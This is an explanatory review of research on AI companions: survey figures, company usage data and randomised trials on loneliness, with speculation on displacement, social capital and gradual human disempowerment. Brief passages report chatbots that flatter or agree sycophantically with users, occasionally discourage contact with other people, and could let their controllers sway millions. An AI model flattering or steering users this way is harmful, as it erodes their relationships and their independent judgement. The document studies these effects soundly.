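# What millions of pleasant AI relationships could do to society as a whole

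## What is the worry, and what do its terms mean?

An AI companion is any AI system that a person uses for friendship, emotional support or romance. Some companies build products for this purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI, an app where users chat with invented characters. People can also come to use general chatbots like ChatGPT this way. Most research on AI companions is about whether they are good or bad for the people who use them. A separate question is how they would affect friendship, family life and politics if a large share of people had one.

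An ordinary user might have a job, a few friends, and a chatbot she enjoys talking to for half an hour most evenings. She now sees one friend about three times a month instead of four, because staying in has become a little more pleasant. It would be odd to call this a harm, and she may not have noticed the change.

Now suppose a hundred million people do the same, each dropping one meeting a month. If none of the friends has a chatbot, 1.2 billion meetings a year stop happening, and in each case the friend had no choice about it. (If the friends all have chatbots too, that figure counts each lost meeting twice, and the total is 600 million.) These figures are only illustrative, and the lost meetings might not matter much, because the friend may see somebody else that evening. But asking users whether they are happy won't show whether the lost meetings matter.

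Posts from an online community for people with AI partners illustrate the gap. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of about 1,500 Reddit posts, found a clear net benefit to the poster's life in 25.4% of them and a clear net harm in 3.0%. Far fewer posts dealt with the poster's relationships with other people. The split was much closer there, with 3.1% of all posts describing improved human relationships, 2.0% damaged ones and 4.0% neutral or mixed effects. People who post in such a forum are presumably more enthusiastic than most users, and their friends and spouses mostly aren't there to give their side.

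### The argument in five claims

The worry about society as a whole is a chain of claims:

1. Many people form AI relationships, meaning repeated social or emotional use of an AI system that the user experiences as a bond.
2. These relationships take the place of some contact with other people.
3. The losses spread to people who do not use AI companions.
4. Family formation (marriage and births) and social capital (roughly, the trust and habits of mutual help in a community) weaken.
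5. People lose some of their capacity to steer their own societies.

Each claim can be false even if all the earlier ones are true, so evidence for one is not evidence for the whole chain. Versions of the argument already circulate widely. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people reason about AI risk, maps an argument that AI will replace human partners, leading people to withdraw from real life and eroding the foundations of society, as well as the opposite argument, that AI companions relieve loneliness. At least one government has acted on the worry. In *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions* (2026), the journalist Maggie Harrison Dupré reports sweeping Chinese rules against "emotional dependence" on chatbots and links them to the country's shortage of births.

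**Many people form AI relationships.** The number depends partly on what counts as one. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford et al., 2025) applies the word "companion" to any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended and even if the user also has practical reasons for using it. This seems right, because a product's label is a poor guide to how people use it. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) reports how Character.AI users described their relationship with its chatbots. Among those still using chatbots a year later, 40.2% had initially described a supportive companion, and 43.8% a tool, assistant or system. Nearly half had described more than one type of use. The claim that many people form AI relationships would be wrong if most use stayed casual or practical, or if people tired of their companions after a few months.

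**AI relationships take the place of human contact.** Displacement is time or attention given to a medium or an AI that would otherwise have gone to people. If the woman with the chatbot would otherwise have spent her half hour watching television, she has taken no time from other people. Interviews in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) give the worry some support, as some young adults with AI partners described spending more and more time with the AI at the expense of friends and offline activities. The paper also suggests a second route that depends less on hours. Some users described relationships in which they could attend almost entirely to their own needs, and the researchers infer that people used to this may come to find the give and take of human relationships more of a burden.

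Displacement may not require an AI relationship. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied ChatGPT users who mostly wanted help with practical tasks. When they had to do without AI, some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead. Small exchanges like these are a good part of how people keep in touch. But an assistant that finishes the work sooner could also leave more time for friends. So a count of AI relationships could miss some of the displacement AI causes and include many relationships that displace nothing.

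An AI companion could affect loneliness and social isolation in opposite ways. Loneliness is the felt gap between the relationships a person has and the ones they want. Social isolation is having little actual contact with other people. The World Health Organization makes the same distinction in *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025), describing loneliness as a painful feeling and isolation as an objective lack of connections. Someone who talks happily to a chatbot every night and sees nobody is isolated but perhaps not lonely, and a survey that measured only loneliness would record an improvement.

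**The losses spread to people who do not use AI.** A spillover, which economists call an externality, is an effect of one person's choice on others who had no say in it. Zhang and colleagues point out that human relationships are reciprocal, so a user who turns from a friend towards an AI also takes company and support away from the friend. Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026), in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks*, argue that people also carry habits formed with AI into their dealings with one another. Spillovers can also benefit others, since a user who has calmed down by talking to a chatbot may be better company afterwards. If friends easily find other company, there may be very little spillover.

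**Family formation and social capital weaken.** Social capital means the networks, habits of mutual help and trust that let people act together. Neighbours have some if they know each other well enough to share school runs or to go to the council together about a dangerous junction. The political scientist Robert Putnam argued in *Bowling Alone* (2000) that taking part in social life maintains social capital. Zhang and colleagues extend his argument to a possible move from "bowling alone" to "chatting alone", though their data concern individual users. People could see their friends less without any effect on marriages, births or local associations, which depend on many other things, such as money and housing. A romantic AI relationship prevents a marriage only if the user would otherwise have married.

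**People lose some capacity to steer their societies.** This is the most speculative claim, and it draws on the broader idea of gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation step by step. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that these systems serve people tolerably well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, citizens and audiences, and that this dependence weakens as AI takes over those roles. They argue that disempowerment could happen without any AI system seizing power, and they expect AI to compete for the role of companion too.

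This last claim doesn't depend on all the others. Knox and colleagues describe a harm they call reduced human social influence, in which AI accounts for a growing share of the influence on people's views and habits as the share from other people shrinks. The woman in the example could keep all her friends and still start taking her opinions from the chatbot. If millions did the same, whoever controlled the chatbots would have a way to sway them all at once. Knox and colleagues say that most of their causal links are hypotheses for others to test. Still, because people could be swayed without losing friends, evidence against displacement would weaken the worry about steering but not rule it out.

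### The rival expectation

The opposing view is that AI relationships mostly add to human contact, or at least do not reduce it. They may fill gaps that no person would have filled, teach social skills, or help people reconnect with one another.

The gap-filling argument is about what users would realistically have had instead. Many people have nobody to talk to at three in the morning, and some have nobody to talk to at all. Knox and colleagues, in a paper mainly about harms, note that AI companions can offer support where stigma or a shortage of mental health care would leave people with none. In these cases the AI displaces no human contact. Nearly all the Replika users interviewed for *Digital Companionship* (2025) said they would still prefer human relationships when circumstances allowed, and one called the AI "more like a complement than a competition". Stated preferences are weak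 evidence of what people will do, but these do count against the idea that users have given up on other people.

A small trial of Noora, an AI coach that gives autistic people practice in responding with empathy, offers some experimental evidence on whether AI can improve social skills. Stanford HAI's *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* describes how researchers assigned half of the 30 participants to use Noora for four weeks, with ten short exercises a day, five days a week. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, the share of suitable empathetic replies in the Noora group rose from about 17% to 51%, while the comparison group barely changed. The researchers also reported that the gains carried over to conversation with people. It is unclear whether an ordinary AI companion teaches anything similar, since Noora corrects its users and a companion that agrees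 with everything gives them little to learn from.

Other systems are meant to connect people more directly. Knox and colleagues mention ElliQ, a tabletop robot that helps older adults call and write to their relatives, and Pengu, an app in which two people look after a virtual pet together. *Digital Companionship* also describes AI relationships as bridges, which help people through a difficult period and give them confidence they can use with others. If AI relationships usually worked this way, a society with a hundred million users might have more human contact than before.

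AI companions may also make no noticeable difference either way. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships over 21 days. Friendships can take longer than three weeks to fade, so the study is better evidence about quick effects than slow ones. All of these outcomes could also occur at once in different people. The effect on society would then depend on how many users experience each outcome, which we can't learn from the most striking cases.

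### What different kinds of study can show

Three kinds of study come up repeatedly in this debate, and they support different conclusions.

A randomised trial assigns people to conditions by chance, so that researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the condition. Zhao and colleagues assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became somewhat less lonely than the one-day group (by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect) and saw more people in person. Because the groups were random, the result can't be explained by lonelier people choosing to use more AI, which is a persistent problem with surveys. But everyone in the trial had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so people who were unwilling to stop using it are probably missing. Researchers also can't learn much about a whole society from a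 trial like this, because it changed AI use for a few hundred scattered people and almost none of the people they knew.

A panel study questions the same people repeatedly without assigning them to different conditions. It can show what tends to come before what over months or years, but it can't establish cause by itself. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, heavier social users of chatbots spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people reported lower well-being. That fits displacement, but the researchers measured in-person time only in the second survey, so the data can't show whether contact fell as chatbot use grew or had been low from the start. Someone who turned to a chatbot because their friends had moved away would look the same in the results.

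A natural experiment compares people whom chance, geography or law exposed to something at different times or in different amounts. It can reveal a cause, sometimes across a whole population, if the groups don't differ in other ways. Company rules can also create natural experiments. Knox and colleagues report that Character.AI decided to bar under-18s from open-ended chats, which would let researchers compare users just below the age limit with users just above it, before and after the change. The comparison would be imperfect because eighteen is also about the age at which many people leave school and move away from their friends, and because a seventeen-year-old who loses access to one chatbot can open another.

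## How many people have AI relationships, and how close are they?

Surveys since 2025 have estimated that between 4% and 72% of people use AI for company. The highest figure is for American teenagers and the lowest is for American adults, so age explains some of the gap. Much of the rest seems to come from differences in what the surveys asked, because some count anyone who has ever chatted with an AI for fun and others count only people who say they want companionship from it.

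### Teenagers and young adults

The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May 28 and August 21, 2026. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion, while 82% had used it to look up information and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who had used AI as a companion may not use it regularly, since nearly half of the young people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada had used AI for any purpose only a few times or not at all in the past month.

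In most countries, young people who used AI as a companion most often rated the quality of the relationship as medium, rather than high or low. Almost half of the Australians rated theirs as high, but only 12% of the Poles did. These ratings may not be directly comparable with ratings of human friendships, since young people may expect different things from each.

Most of these users probably also had a close friend in person. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) reports that 93% did in the median country. Even if the remaining 7% all used AI as a companion, almost four in five of the 33% who used AI this way would have a close friend in person. This estimate is rough because the 93% is a median across countries. Displacement is still possible, since someone can keep a close friend and see them less often.

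Users of AI companions reported more loneliness, and young people with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship. But Gallup's researchers warn that the survey can't show whether loneliness leads people to AI, whether using AI changes their social lives, or whether something else explains both.

The survey also found that young people with better in-person friendships felt lonely less often, while the quality of online-only friendships had no comparable link to loneliness. That could mean friends need to meet in person to relieve loneliness, or that people who are less lonely to begin with find it easier to make good friends nearby.

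In 14 of the 16 countries, the researchers used online samples in which people did not have a known chance of being selected. Such samples can easily include too many heavy internet users, who may also use AI heavily. The Pinterest Impact Fund supported the work.

Other surveys of young people show how much the wording matters. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) gives the 72% figure, from a survey of American teenagers by the non-profit Common Sense Media in April and May 2025. The survey defined AI companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", and counted ChatGPT and Claude among them. More than half of the users, or more than 36% of all the teenagers surveyed, used companions at least a few times a month. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports a similar share from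 a survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. Most of those with a companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. Roughly a third of young people may therefore have fairly recent or regular experience of using AI for company, but the surveys used different questions and their agreement may be partly luck.

### Adults

Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from a research centre at Elon University in North Carolina, classes 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users". The polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 people for the survey from May 18 to 22, 2026. To count, a person had to have used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes:

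- to amuse or entertain themselves
- to share thoughts and experiences
- to ask for advice on personal matters
- for companionship when lonely
- to discuss their feelings or things on their minds
- to role-play situations they might face
- for romantic chat

The news release from Elon University (2026) describes the 27% as having "significant emotional or social interactions" with AI. The screening question can't establish that, because someone who asked ChatGPT for a funny poem in April would qualify.

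In the survey, 1,000 of these users also answered follow-up questions about how close they feel to AI. The last column of the table multiplies each answer's percentage by 27% to estimate the share of all adult internet users.

| Answer | Share of "AI companion users" | Share of all adult internet users |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI to entertain themselves | 66% | 18% |
| Feel emotionally connected to at least one AI tool | 36% | 10% |
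| Used AI to discuss feelings or things on their minds | 32% | 9% |
| Consider their chatbot a friend | 31% | 8% |
| Would miss talking to AI about personal matters a lot | 24% | 6% |
| Used AI for companionship when lonely | 20% | 5% |
| Would rather talk with AI than with friends or family | 11% | 3% |
| Used AI for romantic chat | 9% | 2% |

The groups overlap, so adding the rows together would count some people more than once. If calling a chatbot a friend or feeling emotionally connected to it is a fair sign of a bond, roughly one in ten American adult internet users has an AI relationship. The 3% who would rather talk with AI are more relevant to the worry that AI will displace human relationships. Most of the AI companion users (59%) preferred talking with friends and family, and another 27% valued both about equally. Only 6% said their chatbot at times discouraged them from talking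 with other people, though users might not notice subtle discouragement.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a rate of companionship use close to Elon's. In Pew's survey of February 17 to 23, 2026, 4% of American adults said they ever used chatbots for companionship, compared with about 5% of adult internet users in Elon's. Another Pew figure, for emotional support or advice, was 10%. Most people in Elon's 27% were included because they used chatbots for fun or entertainment, as did 25% of adults in Pew's survey.

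The best figures for Britain come from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 2,028 adults before a trial in which participants talked with an AI for a month. In the past year, 33% had used AI for "companionship, social interaction or emotional support", 8% weekly and 4% daily. If the weekly figure excludes daily users, at most 12% did so every week, a little over a third of those who had done so in the past year. The sample matched the British census, but everyone in it had signed up for a study of conversations with AI, which may have put off people who dislike the idea, so the true shares could be somewhat lower.

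Adults who use AI for company mostly use general chatbots. In the Elon survey, 83% of AI companion users had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. Only 5% in the British survey had used an AI designed for companionship. A survey only about companion apps would miss most people who use AI for company.

Younger adults are more likely to use AI this way. In the British survey, the odds fell by about 2% with each year of age, so a 50-year-old's odds were a little over half those of a 20-year-old. On Elon's broad definition, though, Americans aged 30 to 49 were about as likely to be users (38%) as those aged 18 to 29 (36%). The share fell to 17% at ages 50 to 64 and 14% from 65. Men were somewhat more likely to be users than women (30% against 24%).

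Surveys can also undercount AI companionship. Shimabukuro (2026), a blog review written with AI assistance, criticises Elon's definition as too broad but notes that people may not recognise their own use as companionship. It cites Stanford research on Character.AI in which fewer than 12% of users named companionship as their main reason for using the service, while more than 80% of the conversations they donated involved seeking emotional or social support. People who donate their chats may not be typical, and seeking support once isn't the same as having a companion. Still, the gap suggests that Pew's 4% could be too low as a count of people who get company from AI, since it depends on people accepting the word "companionship".

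### The closest relationships

*My Boyfriend is AI* analyses Reddit posts by people who do call what they have with an AI a relationship, and often use stronger words. One user announced her engagement to a chatbot after five months of dating. She had sent it photographs of rings, and it chose one. Others wear wedding rings for their AI partners or write about grief after a company updated the model. Many had not been looking for a partner and said the relationship grew out of practical use, so they might have told a survey a few months earlier that they used AI for work.

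The posts contain little about AI replacing human relationships. The researchers found six main themes, including romance with AI, introductions of new AI partners, couple pictures and coping with model updates, but none was about leaving a human partner or friends for an AI. Only about 30 posts described damaged human relationships, and about 47 described improved ones.

These counts are too small and uncertain to show which effect is more common. An AI model sorted the posts, and its agreement with a second model was only moderate. Many posts don't mention other people, and the people who wrote them may have lost friends, gained friends or seen no change.

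The sample also favours stories that other members liked, because the researchers could collect only the 1,506 top-ranked posts from a community of more than 27,000 members. The forum itself probably attracts enthusiasts, and the researchers had no information on the posters' age, sex or country. The posts are good evidence that very close AI relationships exist, but not of how common they are.

### Why companies find so little companionship

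Companies that analyse their own users' conversations find that companionship is a small part of chatbot use. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of a 2025 OpenAI study, reports that 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were for games and role-play. OpenAI's researchers called the 1.9% "fairly small", according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*.

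Anthropic reported in June 2025 that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude were "affective", a category that included relationship advice, coaching, counselling, companionship and romantic role-play. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations. In Anthropic's sample from March and April 2026, people asked for personal guidance in about 38,000 of 639,000 conversations, or 6%. The 2.9% and 6% figures aren't directly comparable, because the newer category covers questions about what to do in one's own life, including careers and money, and leaves out people who simply want company.

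The companies' figures can be right even if a third of people sometimes use AI for company, because surveys count people and the companies count messages or conversations. Imagine 100 people who each have 50 conversations with a chatbot in a month, mostly about work, recipes and homework. Thirty of them use two of their conversations for company. A survey would find that 30% of users had sought company from AI, while the company would find 60 such conversations among 5,000, or 1.2%.

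At 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is still about 47 million. We can't tell from this how many people sent them, because a devoted user might send hundreds and someone else only one.

The company figures are a poor measure of AI relationships for two more reasons. First, they leave out services built for companionship, where the share would presumably be far higher. *My Boyfriend is AI* cites a figure of 20,000 requests a second for Character.AI, or about 1.7 billion a day if that rate held around the clock. A request isn't necessarily a message, so this figure is only loosely comparable with ChatGPT's. Second, the companies classify conversations by what people say in them. If a widower chats with ChatGPT about his tomatoes every evening for company, those conversations would probably be classified as gardening.

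### From users to minutes

To judge how AI relationships could affect society, we also need to know how much time they take. If 4% of adults each spent an hour a day with an AI companion, the average across all adults would be 0.04 × 60 = 2.4 minutes a day. The 4% is the share of daily users in Britain, but the hour is an assumption.

Less frequent users add little to the average. If another 8% of adults spent an hour a week with an AI companion, the average would rise by about 0.7 minutes a day. Daily users alone would bring it to 10 minutes a day only if one in six adults spent an hour a day with an AI companion.

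Only some of this time would otherwise have been spent with other people. If that share were a third, the average adult would lose 0.8 minutes of human contact a day, which people would be unlikely to notice. But the loss would fall entirely on the 4% and the people they know. Each user would spend 20 minutes less with other people every day, or more than two hours a week.

The average could also be much higher in some groups than in others. If 12% of people in their twenties spent an hour a day with an AI companion, the average for everyone in their twenties would be 7.2 minutes a day, three times the figure for all adults in the example. Many people look for a partner at that age, so the same amount of time might matter more than it would later in life.

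## What happens when people are assigned an AI companion for a few weeks?

A conversation with an AI companion usually makes people feel less lonely for a short time. Over two to four weeks, most randomised trials have found little or no effect on loneliness, and the largest one found that people became lonelier. The trials used different comparison groups and measured loneliness at different points, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

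### Short-term relief

The best evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI, chatting with another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale among those who chatted with the AI, and by about as much among those who chatted with a person. YouTube made no significant difference, and people who did nothing became about 5 points lonelier. The groups were small (37 to 58 people) because the researchers excluded many participants, mostly for failing a confusing question about the survey. The results held when the researchers included those people.

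The researchers think the AI helped mainly by making people feel heard, meaning they felt that it received what they said with attention, empathy and respect. They tested this with 1,381 people and three chatbots built on the same model. One was a caring companion, one was a formal assistant that avoided emotion, and one could help only with grammar, arithmetic and converting units. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and hardly changed with the third chatbot. On a 100-point scale of feeling heard, the companion's users averaged 71 and the assistant's 25. Feeling heard also accounted for more of the difference in loneliness than the chatbot's perceived competence did. But because the researchers randomised only which chatbot people used, the evidence that the companion reduced loneliness is stronger than the evidence that feeling heard was the reason.

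Another of their experiments lasted a week. One group chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes a day, while the other only answered questions about loneliness. People were about 6 points less lonely after a chat than before, and this happened every day. They were also about 5 points less lonely after chatting than people in the other group.

Loneliness fell gradually over the week in both groups, and about as fast among people who never talked to the AI, so this doesn't show that the relief built up. The clearest result is that each chat helped for a while. Feeling less lonely for part of every evening is still a benefit, even if the loneliness returns by morning.

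### Liking and wanting

Over a longer period, people might tire of an AI companion or come to depend on it. Kirk and colleagues designed their British trial to detect both. They used psychology's distinction between liking, the pleasure of an experience, and wanting, the desire to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes without enjoying them much any more.

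The researchers made five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to what they call "relationship-seeking". The warmest versions joked, talked as if they had their own feelings and experiences, and expressed personal interest in the user.

To set the strength, the researchers first collected thousands of pairs of replies, each pair containing a warm and a cold reply to the same message. They used these to train a steering vector, a list of numbers that represents the direction from cold to warm in the model's internal calculations. Adding the vector while the model writes makes its replies warmer, and subtracting it makes them colder. The researchers multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged.

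The trial used a steered model rather than one instructed to be friendly, because users can talk a model out of an instruction. In tests where a simulated user asked for a different manner halfway through, models following instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of warmth, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a separate study, 297 people found the model steadily warmer at stronger settings, with little loss of coherence. The stronger settings also made the model more sycophantic, so some of the apparent effects of warmth in this trial may come from the model agreeing with users.

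In the main trial, 2,028 adults signed up to talk with one version of an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and to an AI with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered questions again about a month later.

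At first, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the advantage was only 4 points. About half of this change came from people tiring of the warm versions, and the other half from people growing to like the cold ones.

Participants' desire to talk to the AI didn't fade in the same way. Each week, they rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished, which the researchers call separation distress. This distress was 6 points higher on average with the warm versions. It rose over the month, and somewhat faster with warmer versions. Meanwhile, participants felt less and less understood by the AI.

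Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. People are often sad when something they enjoy ends, so this isn't necessarily a bad sign. The researchers classified 23% of participants as having a more worrying pattern, in which they came to want the AI more while liking it less. Another 45% came to like and want it more. For every 23 people who talked with a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more developed the worrying pattern. The classification is based on small changes in a few ratings over a month, so it is far from a diagnosis of addiction.

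Participants could also spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single one. But people were not randomly assigned between the two trials, so the month of use may not explain all of the difference.

Participants found the moderately warm version, at a strength of 0.5, most appealing. It also produced the most attachment and the most interest in having an AI companion in future. The full-strength version seems to have put some people off.

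Commercial models may have been approaching this level of warmth. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on the same 100 prompts, and found that relationship-seeking scores rose by about 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as the steered model at a strength of 0.28. An AI model did the scoring, and the analysis doesn't cover later models. Still, companies have a commercial reason to make models warmer. If they train models on what people prefer in a single conversation, they will overestimate how much people will enjoy that warmth a month later.

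Four weeks with a warm version of the AI had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health. One of the measures, social health, combined loneliness with how connected people were to friends and relatives. The warm versions improved it by an estimated 0.04 standard deviations compared with the cold ones (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10), which is compatible with a small benefit or a very slight harm. Warm conversations improved people's mood at the time, but this effect faded over the month.

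The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than people who had talked to the AI only once, so the researchers suggest that they missed out on a benefit rather than suffered harm. Most people may benefit more from spending ten minutes discussing a topic like housing policy than from going over their problems.

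### Compared with another person

While Kirk and colleagues compared different kinds of AI, a trial at the University of British Columbia compared an AI with a human stranger. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal.

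Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with the chatbot Sam did not reduce loneliness any more than journaling did, though students were in a less negative mood after chatting with it than after journaling.

Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did. Li thinks the chatbot fell short because students could not give anything back to it. The conversations provide some evidence for this, since students were more likely to return support to a person. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert and colleagues, 2026) found this advantage only when the researchers labelled the AI as human. So an AI can apparently write messages that bring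 people closer, but they have less effect when readers know an AI wrote them.

Lila Metko notes in the newsletter BrainPost that the human partners also had the advantage of meeting in person at the start of the study, so each student in this group gained an acquaintance on campus whom they could see again. Freeland Fisher reports in *The human advantage we’re not leveraging* that after the trial, 33% of the students with a human partner kept in touch, while 14% of those with Sam kept chatting to it.

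In another randomised study, with 297 participants, Proctor, Birmingham and colleagues (2026) also found that talking to a person reduced loneliness more than talking to a chatbot did.

These results are a good reason for universities to pair up new students. They are less useful for deciding whether a lonely person should use an AI companion, because few lonely people have a stranger who has agreed to text them every day. For someone who would otherwise spend the evening alone, the journal may be the fairer comparison, and Sam did at least as well. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, points out that students have many chances to meet people and that AI companions might do more for isolated older adults.

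There is some encouraging but weak evidence about older adults. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness. The pilot had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

### Compared with carrying on as usual

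*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports the largest trial, which involved 12,365 French adults. Half had to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. People in the AI group rated the conversations as pleasant, but they became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the others. They also ate more dinners alone and, according to Osmonbekov, spent less time in person with friends and family.

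This is the strongest evidence of harm from any of the trials. The researchers' plan for the trial, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), left open whether daily conversations would help people cope or encourage them to dwell on their problems, and whether they would strengthen human relationships or replace them. The results fit the pessimistic possibility in both cases.

The effects may still have been small. The researchers planned for about 8,000 people to finish, which would let them detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, so a statistically significant result could be too small for anybody to notice. It is also unclear how much the AI itself caused the effects. People in the AI group had to think about their feelings and concerns every day, unlike those in the other group, and writing in a diary might have made them feel worse too. A third group that kept a diary, as in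 the Canadian trial, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving someone less inclined to go out or call a friend. Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago who commented on the trial, thinks chatbots don't give people a sense of being known by another person. That could explain why the conversations didn't help, but it less easily explains why people who had them became lonelier than those who didn't.

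The American experiment, in which Zhao and colleagues had people give up AI, found an effect in the same direction as the French one. Participants who went without AI for two weeks were still less lonely than the others two weeks later, by 0.16 standard deviations. Most participants, though, used ChatGPT for practical tasks rather than companionship. Giving up AI had no significant effect on mood or general well-being, and 42% of those who described their social lives during the two weeks reported little or no change.

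More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%). If those who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, giving up AI would look more helpful than it was. The researchers tried to adjust for dropouts and got similar results, but such adjustments can't account for every difference between those who left and those who stayed.

Two other trials found no clear effect of the assigned activity. Guingrich and Graziano had 183 people spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with an AI companion or playing word games. The chats had no significant effect on social health. Four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). This is some evidence that AI companions aren't unusually addictive, at least for people who didn't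 seek one out.

Guingrich and Graziano's study had 183 people in two roughly equal groups, so a simple comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. That threshold is four times the effect on loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found during their experiment. Guingrich and Graziano's result is therefore evidence against a large effect within three weeks, but only weak evidence against a small one.

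*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants either typed or talked to a chatbot with a neutral or expressive voice, and they discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. An early version reported slightly better outcomes for voice after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. But people assigned to voice used it for longer, so the adjustment weakened the random comparison. The revised version found no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

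Participants who chose to use the chatbot more finished the month lonelier, socialised less, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels. Because the researchers did not assign how long people used the chatbot, loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the other way round. The trial also can't show whether using the chatbot was better or worse than not using it, because every participant used it.

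### Why the results differ

The table compares the trials' findings on loneliness. Kirk et al. and Guingrich and Graziano included loneliness in broader assessments of social health.

| Trial | What people did | Compared with | When researchers measured loneliness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Chatted with an AI companion for a week | Answering questions only | Straight after each chat | Less lonely |
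| UBC | Chatted with a supportive AI for two weeks | A journal or a fellow student | At the end | No better than the journal, worse than the student |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Chatted with an AI companion for three weeks | Word games | During the three weeks | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | Talked with a warm AI for four weeks | A cold AI | At the end | No significant difference |
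| Fréget and colleagues | Had personal AI conversations for four weeks | Life as usual | At the end | Lonelier |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gave up AI for two weeks | Giving it up for one day | During the two weeks and two weeks later | Less lonely |

The results seem to depend most on when researchers asked about loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues asked right after a chat and found that people felt less lonely. The trials that asked at the end of several weeks mostly found no such improvement. Both findings can be true, since someone can feel better after every conversation and be just as lonely at the end of the month. Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern within a single trial, in which warm conversations improved mood but not psychosocial health.

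How helpful a chatbot looks also depends on the comparison, since it can do better than 15 minutes of doing nothing but worse than a new acquaintance. Kirk and colleagues found no difference between warm and cold AI, which is compatible with the French result because both kinds of AI could have made people slightly lonelier than having no conversations at all.

An AI companion can also affect people's relationships without changing how much time they spend with others, so a study that counted only those hours would miss the effect. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal dilemmas with an AI every other day for three weeks. Those with a sycophantic AI, which agreed with them and supported their views, spent as much time with other people as those with a neutral one. But they were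 slightly less satisfied with that time, rating it 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They also became almost as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

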